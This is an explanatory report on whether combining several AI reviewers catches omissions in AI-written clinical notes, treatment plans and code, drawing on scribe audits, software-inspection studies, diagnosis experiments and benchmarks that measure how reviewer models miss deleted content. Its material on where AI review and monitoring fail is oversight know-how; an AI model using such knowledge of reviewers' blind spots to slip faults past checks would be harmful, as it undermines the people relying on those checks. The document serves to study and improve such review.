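# Can ensembles of AI reviewers catch each other's omissions?

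## What an omission is and how AI reviewers are combined

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft medical advice, write up doctors' appointments and produce computer code. Their drafts contain faults, and one common safeguard is to ask another model, called a reviewer, what is wrong with the draft. An ensemble combines the findings of two or more reviewers, or of repeated runs of the same one.

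An omission is something an output should contain but doesn't, such as a recorded allergy, while an error of commission is something it contains but shouldn't, such as a wrong dose or a false statement. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI medical advice using questions that physicians had sent to specialists, includes the case of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good plan orders a urine test, prescribes a standard antibiotic and tells the patient when to come back. Leaving out the urine test is an omission, ordering an unnecessary advanced scan is an error of commission, and a bad plan can easily have both.

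Code has the same two kinds of fault. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that deletes customer accounts after 365 days or more without activity. If the function never checks whether the person running it has permission to delete accounts, that is an omission. If it tests for "more than 365 days", that is a commission, because the comparison is off by a day. A reviewer can point to the line with the wrong comparison, but there is no such line for the missing permission check.

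To separate omissions from commissions, Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate every plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more is an omission, recommending one that scores 3 or less is a commission, and actions in between count as neither. The right drug at a different dose earns half credit. By this scoring, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI advice they tested.

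### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed outputs it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

A reviewer's detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags every draft scores 100% on detection. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from clinical notes and found that one reviewer flagged 40.3% of the damaged notes but also 31.8% of the notes with nothing removed.

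Precision follows from those two rates and from how common faults are. If a share p of the drafts is flawed, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

If one note in five were flawed, the reviewer above would have a precision of about 24%, compared with 20% for someone choosing notes at random. If half the notes were flawed, the same reviewer's precision would rise to 56% without it getting any better at its job. Precision on a test set full of faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where faults may be rarer.

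Researchers also compute detection over individual faults instead of whole outputs, which is the harder standard. For example, if a plan is missing a necessary urine test and a reviewer calls it incomplete because it lacks an unnecessary blood test, the reviewer has flagged a flawed plan but has not found the omission.

### What each reviewer receives

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of combining models, and the urinary infection example shows how they differ. Suppose model A has written the plan but left out the urine test.

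In self-review, A receives the patient's case and its own plan, with a request to check and revise it. No other model takes part.

In a serial chain, model B receives the case and A's plan and writes a revised plan, which may then go to model C. Wu and colleagues gave each model the entire input and output of all earlier models, so C had the case, A's plan and B's revision. B may well propose the urine test, but its review of the case isn't independent of A's plan.

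In a parallel ensemble, models A, B and C each write a plan for the case without seeing the others' plans. An integrator, which is one more model call, then receives the case with all three plans and writes the final plan. If only B ordered the urine test, the integrator determines whether the test stays in the final plan.

A fixed rule can replace the integrator. Suppose three reviewers each read A's plan and list its faults without seeing the others' lists. Under a union, the final list keeps every fault that any reviewer reported. Under a majority vote, it keeps only those that more than half reported. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing the missing urine test, the union catches it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and the majority vote catches it 22% of the time. The vote does worse than one reviewer working alone because voting raises detection only for faults that each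 reviewer finds more than half the time. However, the union also lets through more false alarms. A mistaken complaint that each reviewer has a 10% chance of making reaches the final list 27% of the time under the union and 3% under the vote. Real reviewers are also not independent. When they miss the same items more often than chance would predict (correlated misses), the union improves detection by less than these figures suggest.

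In a debate, the models first answer separately, as in a parallel ensemble. Each model then receives the others' answers and defends or revises its own, for one or more rounds, until a vote or a judging model decides the result. From the second round on, each answer depends partly on the other models' earlier answers.

The arrangements also differ in how much computation they need. Self-review takes two model calls, counting the draft, and a parallel ensemble of three with an integrator takes four. Three models that answer and then revise once make six calls, not counting any used to judge the outcome, and the later calls are longer because each model has more to read.

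### Why omissions need an answer key

A checker can look for errors of commission by comparing each statement in an output with the record, but this method does not work for omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that in legal drafting, nothing in a document indicates a binding precedent that the tool missed, and the only way to find it is to redo the research. Counting omissions therefore requires an answer key, a reference list of what the output should contain. If the key also lacks an item, the count will not include it.

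Some tasks allow a complete answer key. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and asked for every word on it with, for example, a double letter. A program can find every such word. For another task, they used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, as the key. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a model that supplied one of those lost marks for a correct answer.

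Medicine is closer to WordNet. Wu and colleagues built their answer key by asking eight language models for good and bad actions in each case, merging the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249, and having physicians rate the result. A useful action that none of the models suggested was unlikely to make the list. The human starting material also had gaps. In 61% of the cases, the specialists who vetted them made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing case details.

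An easier method is to treat a clinician's note as the answer key. Fox and colleagues tested how safe this is by having a model compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with the transcripts of their consultations. The notes came from two public collections of mock consultations, PriMock57 from Britain and ACI-Bench from the United States. All 98 differed from their transcripts in at least one material way, meaning one that could change the patient's management or how someone understands the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. More than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. In other cases the note overstated the doctor's certainty. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

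The 100% figure partly reflects the method. A single model audited the notes under a strict rubric, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design, so the clinician probably saw no need to write down some of the "missing" facts. Even after allowing generously for this, seven to eleven material discrepancies per note is a lot for a reference treated as the truth. Incomplete reference notes also distort scores. If the reference omits an allergy, an AI note that also omits it loses no marks, while one that records it may lose marks for inventing it.

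Fox and colleagues built their own key instead, by having a model list the facts in each transcript and other models audit the list. On consultations for which people had already written such lists, the method recovered 646 of 650 facts. It also found 13 that the human authors had missed, mostly safety advice and symptoms that the patient had denied. But before the team cut its lists back to the essential items, they had 42 required facts per consultation, against 24 in the human lists. The same note will show more omissions when checked against a longer list.

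### How common omissions are in AI clinical notes

The best-studied case is the AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents read scripts of real appointments aloud to two commercial scribes and then mark the errors in 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes and graded the notes against experts' lists of key elements. Omissions averaged 76.3% of errors, and two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

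The highest figure, 86.3%, comes from a 2024 study by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* tested an older general-purpose model, not a scribe product, on typed transcripts. Anderson and colleagues reused its 14 consultations and lists of key elements, so the two results are not fully independent.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues report what fifty doctors found when they checked 450 consultation notes written by GPT-4. The omission rate was 3.45%, or 1,712 omitted sentences out of 49,590 in the transcripts. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, or 191 sentences out of 12,999 in the notes that the consultation did not support. Because the rates have different denominators, omissions outnumbered hallucinations nine to one, although the ratio of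 the two rates is only a little over two to one. The doctors classed 44% of hallucinations as major, against 16.7% of omissions, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). All the authors worked for a company that makes an AI scribe, and they tested only one model.

### Why the counts disagree

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a fourth audit of scribe notes and a companion to the team's work on reviewers, examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and put omissions at 23.1% of errors, a far lower share than in the other audits. Its scribes may have been better at including things, but the method of counting explains much of the gap. One model proposed possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. To test the effect of the instructions, the team ran one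 of the refuting models again on 1,295 of the proposals, with the same evidence. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to judge like an informal reader about to sign the note.

Strict judging rejects a larger share of proposed omissions than of proposed fabrications, because one can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note, whereas an invented fact can be checked against the transcript. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and 6.1% of the proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it is absent from the section where a reader would look for it, and some of the ten would have been upheld under that rule. Two clinicians separately judged 13 rejected proposals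 of various kinds without knowing the panel's verdict, and both thought every one was a genuine error. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 23.1% figure comes from the strict end of the range.

Omission rates also depend on what is counted. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission, close to the 18% that physicians reported for 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Omissions can also make up a larger share of errors even as errors become rarer. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), omission was the type of harm in 60.4% of the harmful answers from groups of models, compared with 44.5% for single models, but the groups gave harmful answers less often. Differences in method don't explain all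 of the variation, since the two products that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 points under the same method.

Researchers disagree about whether adding reviewers is a good way to find omissions. Some argue that models from different companies make partly different errors, so each reviewer can supply what another missed. Wu and colleagues support this view with their results on mixed teams. Others, including Chen and colleagues, are sceptical because a reviewer can read a wrong item and challenge it, but must think of a missing item unaided, which the author has just failed to do. A third group would rather spend the money on one strong model, arguing that weak reviewers add cost and can make a good draft worse.

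## The case for mixing reviewers: each lists what the others forgot

Supporters of mixed teams can accept the sceptics' point that a reviewer has to identify a missing item unaided. That is a reason to use several reviewers, because only one of them has to identify it. Suppose model A's plan for the urinary infection tells the patient when to come back but omits the urine test, while model B, from another company, orders the test but omits the return advice. The combined list has both items.

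Mixing reviewers works only if the models forget different things, and supporters expect them to because developers train their models on different data and in different ways. GitHub (2026), which offers a coding assistant with a reviewer from a second developer, argues that a model checking its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". Wu and colleagues found that their models did 2.6 points better when reviewing another model's advice than when reviewing their own, and suggest that different systems make "partially uncorrelated errors". The argument holds even if only some of the gaps differ.

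Supporters can also point out that an omission is much easier to check once a reviewer has named it. When B writes "order a urine test", anyone can see whether A's plan includes one and whether this patient needs it. The hard part is thinking of the test, and only one reviewer has to do that.

### Why voting suits errors and pooling suits gaps

Let p be the chance that a reviewer reports a particular omission. If the reviewers are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

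union = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a majority of three, either exactly two reviewers report the omission, which can happen in three ways, or all three do:

majority vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 0.3, these formulas give the 66% and 22% in the urine-test example. They also apply to false alarms. If each reviewer flags about 6% of sound drafts, the union flags about 16.9% of them and the vote flags about 1.0%.

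The table applies these rates to 100 drafts, 20 of which lack a necessary test.

| Rule | Omissions found (of 20) | Sound drafts flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 4.8 | 56% |
| Union of three | 13.1 | 13.6 | 49% |
| Majority vote of three | 4.3 | 0.8 | 84% |

Compared with one reviewer, the union finds about seven more missing tests and raises about nine more false alarms. The union is worth using if a missed test does much more harm than an unnecessary query. The vote raises the fewest false alarms but finds fewer omissions than a single reviewer.

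Voting works much better on wrong content than on omissions. Suppose a draft contains a tenfold overdose, which each reviewer notices 80% of the time because the number is on the page. A majority of three reviewers catches it 89.6% of the time, and voting still cuts false alarms to about 1%, so it beats a single reviewer on both counts. The gap between wrong content and omissions widens in larger groups. With five reviewers, a majority catches the overdose 94% of the time. If each reviewer notices an omission 30% of the time, a majority of the five catches only 16% of omissions, while their combined lists include 83%.

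When only one reviewer reports a finding, neither rule can determine whether it is correct. An integrator might, because it can look at the draft and the case again. If it receives the union's list from the table, keeps 90% of the true findings and rejects 70% of the false ones, detection is 59% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, both better than one reviewer's. But if it keeps fewer than 46% of the true findings, detection falls below one reviewer's 30%. An integrator that discounts any finding reported by only one reviewer behaves much like a majority vote.

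### Several teams inspecting one document

Software engineers tried pooling reviewers' findings long before language models existed. In 1990 Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed N-fold inspection, in which several small teams separately inspect the same user requirements document and then combine what they find. User requirements set out what a program should do before anyone writes it. Omissions matter at that stage because programmers may never build a function that the requirements leave out.

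Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, gave nine teams a document with planted faults. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi (1997), in *The performance of the N-fold requirement inspection method*, compared the results with those of their own experiments on two shorter documents. All the teams had three members, mostly final-year computing students.

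Pooling the teams' findings more than doubled the share of faults found in each of these three documents. For a railway control system, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average and nine teams together found 77.8%. The share rose from 38.9% with one team to 83.3% with seven for a costume shop's stock and customer system, and from 36% to 76.4% with eight for a missile launcher. Extra time helped much less than extra teams. Seven teams given 40 minutes for the costume-shop document did about as well as seven others given 20.

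The costume-shop document is the most useful of the three here because Kantorowitz and colleagues list its faults. Of the 18 they planted, 11 are omissions, such as no procedure for updating the stock and no plan for backups, and seven are contradictions. In one run with seven teams, no fault appeared on every team's list, and most appeared on fewer than half of the lists. A majority vote would therefore have left out most of the faults, even though the teams together found 15 of the 18.

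All seven teams missed the remaining three faults. If the paper's chart numbers the faults in the same order as its appendix, all three were omissions: the document didn't mention online help, didn't specify what an invoice contains and didn't separate seasonal stock from the rest. The two faults that the most teams found, six each, were both contradictions. This is a single run, but it suggests that pooling can catch many omissions and still miss some that nobody on the team thinks of.

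Kantorowitz and colleagues included that remainder in a simple model. One team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls in a straight line to zero as faults get harder. The remaining faults are never found, however many teams look. The average chance among the findable faults is 45%. If 80% of all faults are findable, as the final-year students' results roughly implied, one team should find 0.8 × 0.45 = 36% of the total, which is close to what the experiments showed. For less experienced students, the ceiling was about 60%. Eight teams of them found 62.1% of the costume-shop faults, well short of what seven teams of final-year students found, so adding reviewers helps but doesn't fully make up for weaker ones.

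These experiments have two weaknesses as a guide to AI review. The researchers counted only the planted faults, so false reports did not lower a team's score. The students had also attended a lecture on the kinds of fault to look for, including missing content. In another run the instructor forgot to explain this, and the students found so few omissions that the researchers discarded the experiment. That run may be the closest match to asking a model what is wrong with a draft without telling it what to look for.

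### Doctors and models diagnosing together

A more recent precedent mixes people with language models. When doctors see a patient with unexplained symptoms, they often write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that might be responsible. Leaving the patient's actual disease off the list is an omission.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 physician responses and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. The models are now several generations old.

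The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The best model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases, and a physician supplied it in 30% of those, so one physician would add the right answer in about one case in ten. Physicians also left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those.

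To merge the lists, the researchers gave each diagnosis a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They weighted the scores by how accurate each source had been on a separate set of cases, then added them up. Zöller and colleagues describe this as a form of weighted majority voting, but it has no 50% threshold. A diagnosis that only one source proposed can still make the final list if that source ranked it high enough, so the method keeps many of the rare findings that a strict majority vote would discard.

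Combining the five models without any physicians also put the correct diagnosis in the top five more often than any single model did. The combination's top-ranked diagnosis was correct only about as often as the best model's. This fits the argument that pooling models helps more with adding forgotten diagnoses than with choosing the most likely one.

However, the result supports mixing models with people more strongly than mixing models with each other. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was largest when both sides were wrong. Physicians were therefore a better source of missing diagnoses than their accuracy alone would suggest. The cases came from a teaching platform that may favour interesting problems, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. Each case also had one answer, sometimes with accepted alternatives,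 whereas a treatment plan may need a dozen separate items.

In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for specialist-level cases, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians who had help needed to combine the model's advice with their own judgment, and they often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had included everything the model recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's advice alone.

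### Products that pair two developers' models

Two large software companies began selling tools based on this idea in 2026. In April GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewer inside its command-line coding assistant. When one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed its plans, code and tests. In May GitHub added the reverse, with Claude reviewing the work of GPT models.

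GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* suggests asking the reviewer "What edge cases are missing?", so finding omissions is one of the reviewer's intended uses. The reviewer cannot change files. It reports to the coding model, which decides what to do with the criticism and may therefore dismiss a correct finding about its own work.

GitHub tested the pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

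These scores measure whether the finished code works, not which faults the reviewer found. Of the three examples GitHub describes, two are plainly errors of commission: a scheduler that would start and immediately exit, and a loop that kept overwriting its own results. The third is closer to an omission, because the new code had stopped saving a value that three other files needed. GitHub doesn't report a test with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so the gain could come from having any reviewer at all, or from GPT-5.4 being stronger than Sonnet, rather than from the two models overlooking different things.

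Microsoft combines models in Researcher, a Microsoft 365 Copilot tool that writes research reports. Its Critique feature uses them in series. A GPT model writes a report and, according to Microsoft, Claude gives it a second pass "to strengthen structure and completeness". A second feature, Model Council, uses them in parallel, with GPT and Claude each writing a report. Another model summarises where the reports agree and what each one adds, but the user still gets both reports in full and can find anything the summary leaves out.

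A Microsoft employee writing as gauravanand (2026) reported results for Critique in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, based on 100 research tasks, each run five times. Critique scored higher than the single-model version of Researcher by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Breadth and depth, which improved the most, is the closest of these to a measure of omissions. The post credits the reviewer with finding missing angles and closing gaps in coverage, which is plausible, but it gives no count of missing items before and after review.

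The design also limits how much missing content Critique can supply. Microsoft wanted the reviewer to improve the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but looking for missing content is part of an author's job. The post attributes the better citations mainly to better use of the sources already found, not to wider coverage. Like GitHub's test, the comparison doesn't include a second pass by the same model. TechRadar's *When intelligence and trust move together AI stops being an experiment* adds that Microsoft did not compare Critique with newer models such as GPT-5.4 working alone.

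### Whether a merged list just says more

Three reviewers together may catch more omissions than one simply because they usually list more items. A reviewer that listed every known medical test would find every missing test. If three models each name five possible omissions and the merged list has twelve different items, that list has twelve chances to find a real omission instead of five. One model asked to name twelve might have done just as well.

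This objection applies to the software inspections, because they didn't count false reports, but mostly not to the diagnosis study. Zöller and colleagues compared the first five entries of the merged list with the five that each model gave, so the merged list did better because it had better candidates, not because it was longer.

Wu and colleagues' 2.6-point advantage falls somewhere in between. They compared teams of the same size with the same final reviewer, so the mixed teams didn't gain from extra rounds of review. Their score penalises harmful recommendations but ignores recommendations that match nothing on the answer key, so a team could add some of those without lowering its score. They found that a penalty for long answers hardly changed the ranking of models, but that is weak evidence about mixed teams, whose 2.6-point lead could still come partly from longer plans.

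Limiting the length of the list answers only half of the objection. Five runs of the same model will produce somewhat different lists, and merging those might find as many omissions as merging lists from five developers' models. Zöller and colleagues did not test this. A proper control would have three arms: one list from one model, three merged lists from separate runs of that model, and three merged lists from different models of similar strength. The experimenters would cut every final list to the same length, then count the real and false omissions. If the second arm did better than the first, the gain would come from repetition, and any further gain in the third would come from mixing developers.

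## The case against: a reviewer checks what is written, not what is missing

A mixed team finds an omission only if one of its members thinks of the missing item. Sceptics doubt that this happens often enough to be worth paying for, because reviewers mostly read what is already on the page. Chen and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument and tested it on word lists. Fox and colleagues tested a similar idea on clinical notes.

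### Why a clean review can't prove a draft complete

Chen and colleagues begin with an imaginary reviewer that can correctly judge whether any item it names belongs in the output. But the reviewer can't check every conceivable item, and nobody has told it how many items there should be or what kinds.

Suppose a draft plan for a urinary infection contains an antibiotic and advice on when to come back. That might be a complete plan for one patient, while another also needs a urine test. Both items belong in the plan for either patient, so checking them doesn't show whether anything is missing. The reviewer can't tell whether the plan is complete unless it also checks whether the patient needs a urine test. An unnecessary scan is much easier to catch, because it appears in the draft and a single check exposes it.

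Suppose two possible answer keys agree about everything in a draft but differ about something outside it. A reviewer gets the same results under both keys unless it names an item that is in one and not the other. To rule out every omission, it would have to check everything the draft leaves out. This applies to people as well as models, and also to panels, which name more candidates than a single reviewer but still not all of them.

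The argument implies only that "no problems found" is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Reviewers may still notice some omissions. Telling a reviewer the correct number of items would help it detect that the draft is incomplete, but it would still have to work out what to add.

If reviewers only delete things, and do so accurately, each round of review raises the draft's precision but leaves the share of necessary items it contains unchanged. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in a school-assessment system they ran, in which models wrote answer keys for fill-in questions and then reviewed them. From round to round, wrong answers in the keys decreased while missing answers increased. An automated grader eventually attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. However, when the same grader rechecked fill-in items it had failed, it reached the same verdict only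 25% of the time, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

### Judging words one at a time and listing them all

One test of how well models think of the items is Chen and colleagues' word-list task, which used 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule such as the one about double letters. In one version the model listed every word that fit the rule, and in the other it judged one word at a time.

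They scored both versions by F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of the correct words that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only when both are high. The main results come from Qwen2.5, a family of open models that differ in size.

| Model size (parameters) | F1 when judging each word | F1 when listing all the words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 |
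| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Larger models did better at both tasks, but they were still worse at listing than at judging. The same thing happened with lists of whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", where judging was nearly perfect (0.94 to 1.00) and listing reached only 0.66 to 0.79. The models didn't need to remember anything, because they were given every candidate.

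Clerical errors explain some of the gap. Of the words in the smallest model's answers, 42% weren't on the list it was given. A form with a box to tick for every word raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging. The models could express the rules correctly but didn't apply them reliably to all 15 words when they had to produce the answer in one go. When Chen and colleagues had them write each rule as a short program and then ran the programs on the lists, three of the four sizes scored between 0.98 and 1.00 (the team didn't test the largest).

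That suggests letting the model work through the words before answering. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging. With reasoning on at a low setting, it scored 0.98 for both, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 started with a smaller gap, and reasoning cut it from 0.08 to 0.035.

This is the most important qualification to the sceptics' case, since current models often reason before they answer. But it applies to sets defined by a simple rule, and no such rule defines the contents of a treatment plan. Reasoning also gave less consistent gains when the same two models wrote tests for code. Chen and colleagues didn't try reasoning on their synonym task, which is the most like medicine in that it has no rule to apply.

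### Planting faults in a finished list

So far the models had only written lists. To test reviewing, Chen and colleagues took 240 WordNet synonym sets and made three versions of each: one unchanged, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words deleted. The reviewer saw the meaning, an example sentence and the list, and could name words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Unsupported additions per untouched list |
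|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. They readily suggested additions, about one per list even when the list was complete, but rarely suggested the right words. The largest model restored more of the deleted words, but it also proposed almost five times as many unsupported ones. The problem of the longer list therefore also arises with a single reviewer.

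GPT-5.1 did much better on the flawed lists. It caught 86% of the wrong words in the synonym lists and restored 57% of the missing ones. On 114 of the rule-based lists, where it could see all 15 candidates, it caught 94% and restored 64%. But it also proposed additions to 84% of the untouched synonym lists and 54% of the untouched rule-based ones, though nothing was missing from them.

Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the second kind of figure from the first. On the rule-based lists, the difference is 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, though the 9 might be due to chance. On the synonym lists, it is 20 points for wrong words and minus 27 for missing words.

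The subtraction understates how well a reviewer finds omissions. Any unneeded word counts as a false addition, but a restored omission counts only if it is the exact word the researchers deleted. With synonyms, a reviewer guessing at random would hardly ever name that word, so a reviewer that names it 57% of the time has real ability, whatever its corrected score. Some of its "false" additions may also be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. The result does show that a suggested addition from GPT-5.1 is poor evidence that a list is incomplete, because GPT-5.1 also suggests additions to most complete lists. A person or another system still has to separate the good suggestions from the bad.

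### Ten runs of the same model

Several runs might find words that one run misses. Chen and colleagues had each Qwen model write ten lists, with the randomness turned up so that the lists would differ, and then combined the lists. The same model then judged every word in the combined list and kept the ones it accepted. Chen and colleagues had predicted that this self-review would close most of the gap between listing and judging.

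The final lists scored lower than a single list for three of the four models and slightly higher for the 14-billion-parameter model (0.207 against 0.192). A caption in the paper attributes these figures to the rule-based lists, but they match the synonym task.

Pooling did find more words. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the pooled lists contained 52% of the accepted synonyms, compared with 40% for a single list. But only about 6% of the words in the pool were on WordNet's list, and the model was bad at picking them out. After it filtered the pool, recall fell back to 39%. Judging had looked easy when the researchers supplied the wrong candidates, but it was much harder when they were the model's own guesses, many of which were near misses.

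Repeated sampling alone also reached a limit. When all the candidate words were on the page, 16 samples together contained only about 80% of the correct ones.

These results partly support the case for ensembles. Repeated runs do produce items that a single run misses, which the earlier argument for the union depends on. The integrator was the weak point, and it was the same model that had made the suggestions. A different model might have filtered the pool better, but the experiment didn't include one.

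### Finding a deleted line with the original in hand

In medicine and law, reviewers often have a source document that contains everything the draft should include. In those cases, the proof about incomplete checking mostly doesn't apply, because the reviewer can go through the source line by line instead of having to guess what might be missing.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured how well models detect omissions in about the easiest setting possible. They took poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers, then gave the model both versions and asked it to list exactly what was missing. A few lines of ordinary code can solve all 4,302 problems.

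The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 of 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning came second with 70%, and the weakest model scored 15%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

The comparison with insertions is more informative than the absolute scores. Fu and colleagues gave three of the models poems and code changes with lines from *Harry Potter* inserted at about the same rate as the deletions. All three scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. With deleted lines, they had scored between 30% and 74% on the poems and between 29% and 36% on the code. Part of the difference may be that a line from a novel stands out in code, whereas the deleted lines were ordinary.

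Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is how transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, process text. Transformers use attention, which weighs the other positions in the text by relevance, and a deleted line has no position to weigh. To test this, the team put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick.

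The markers clearly help, but they show how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task much easier for almost any reader, including a person. The test therefore fits the explanation about attention without ruling out others. The markers also aren't a practical fix, since anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions.

Reasoning helped only a little here, raising Gemini's average from 64% to 71% and Claude's from 67% to 70%. Reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the original document contained. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for review because a good draft may have only one omission.

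### Removing one fact from a clinical note

Noticing that a poem is missing a line is very different from noticing that a clinical note is missing an allergy. A clinical note rewords and condenses a conversation, so a reviewer has to decide which facts the note needs and whether it preserves their meaning.

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes. Each pair consists of a note checked for completeness and a copy with one change. In 298 of the copies a fact is missing, and in the other 202 the team added or altered something. To make a pair with a missing fact, they repaired a clinician's note until it contained every essential fact on their answer key. They then mapped every place where the note stated each fact and deleted one of the facts. Models from two families checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

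Removing a fact completely was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the check. The team discarded the failures and also built pairs in which some of the information remains. Of the 293 omission pairs used for the main tests, 150 have no trace of the fact, 86 keep a fragment, and 57 still state it elsewhere.

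They then tested eight designs for a reviewer, all using one model from OpenAI's GPT family. The designs varied in whether the reviewer checked only accuracy or completeness as well, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure is how often the reviewer rates the damaged note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a note judged on its own, which is closer to real use because in practice nobody has the complete note to compare against.

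| Checks | Answer | Runs | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
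| Accuracy and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four designs were not told to look for omissions, so it is unsurprising that they missed them. The last four were told to, but still scored only 0.54 to 0.63. Of these, the two yes/no designs raised far too many false alarms to be useful, and the other two flagged damaged and complete notes at almost the same rate.

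Even the best design did only moderately well when the fact was missing from the entire note (0.69), and it was close to guessing when the note still stated the fact elsewhere (0.53). Such a note can still be deficient. For example, an allergy mentioned only in the discussion of treatment is missing from the allergy list. In 55 of the 61 pairs in the full set where the note still stated the fact, it appeared under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

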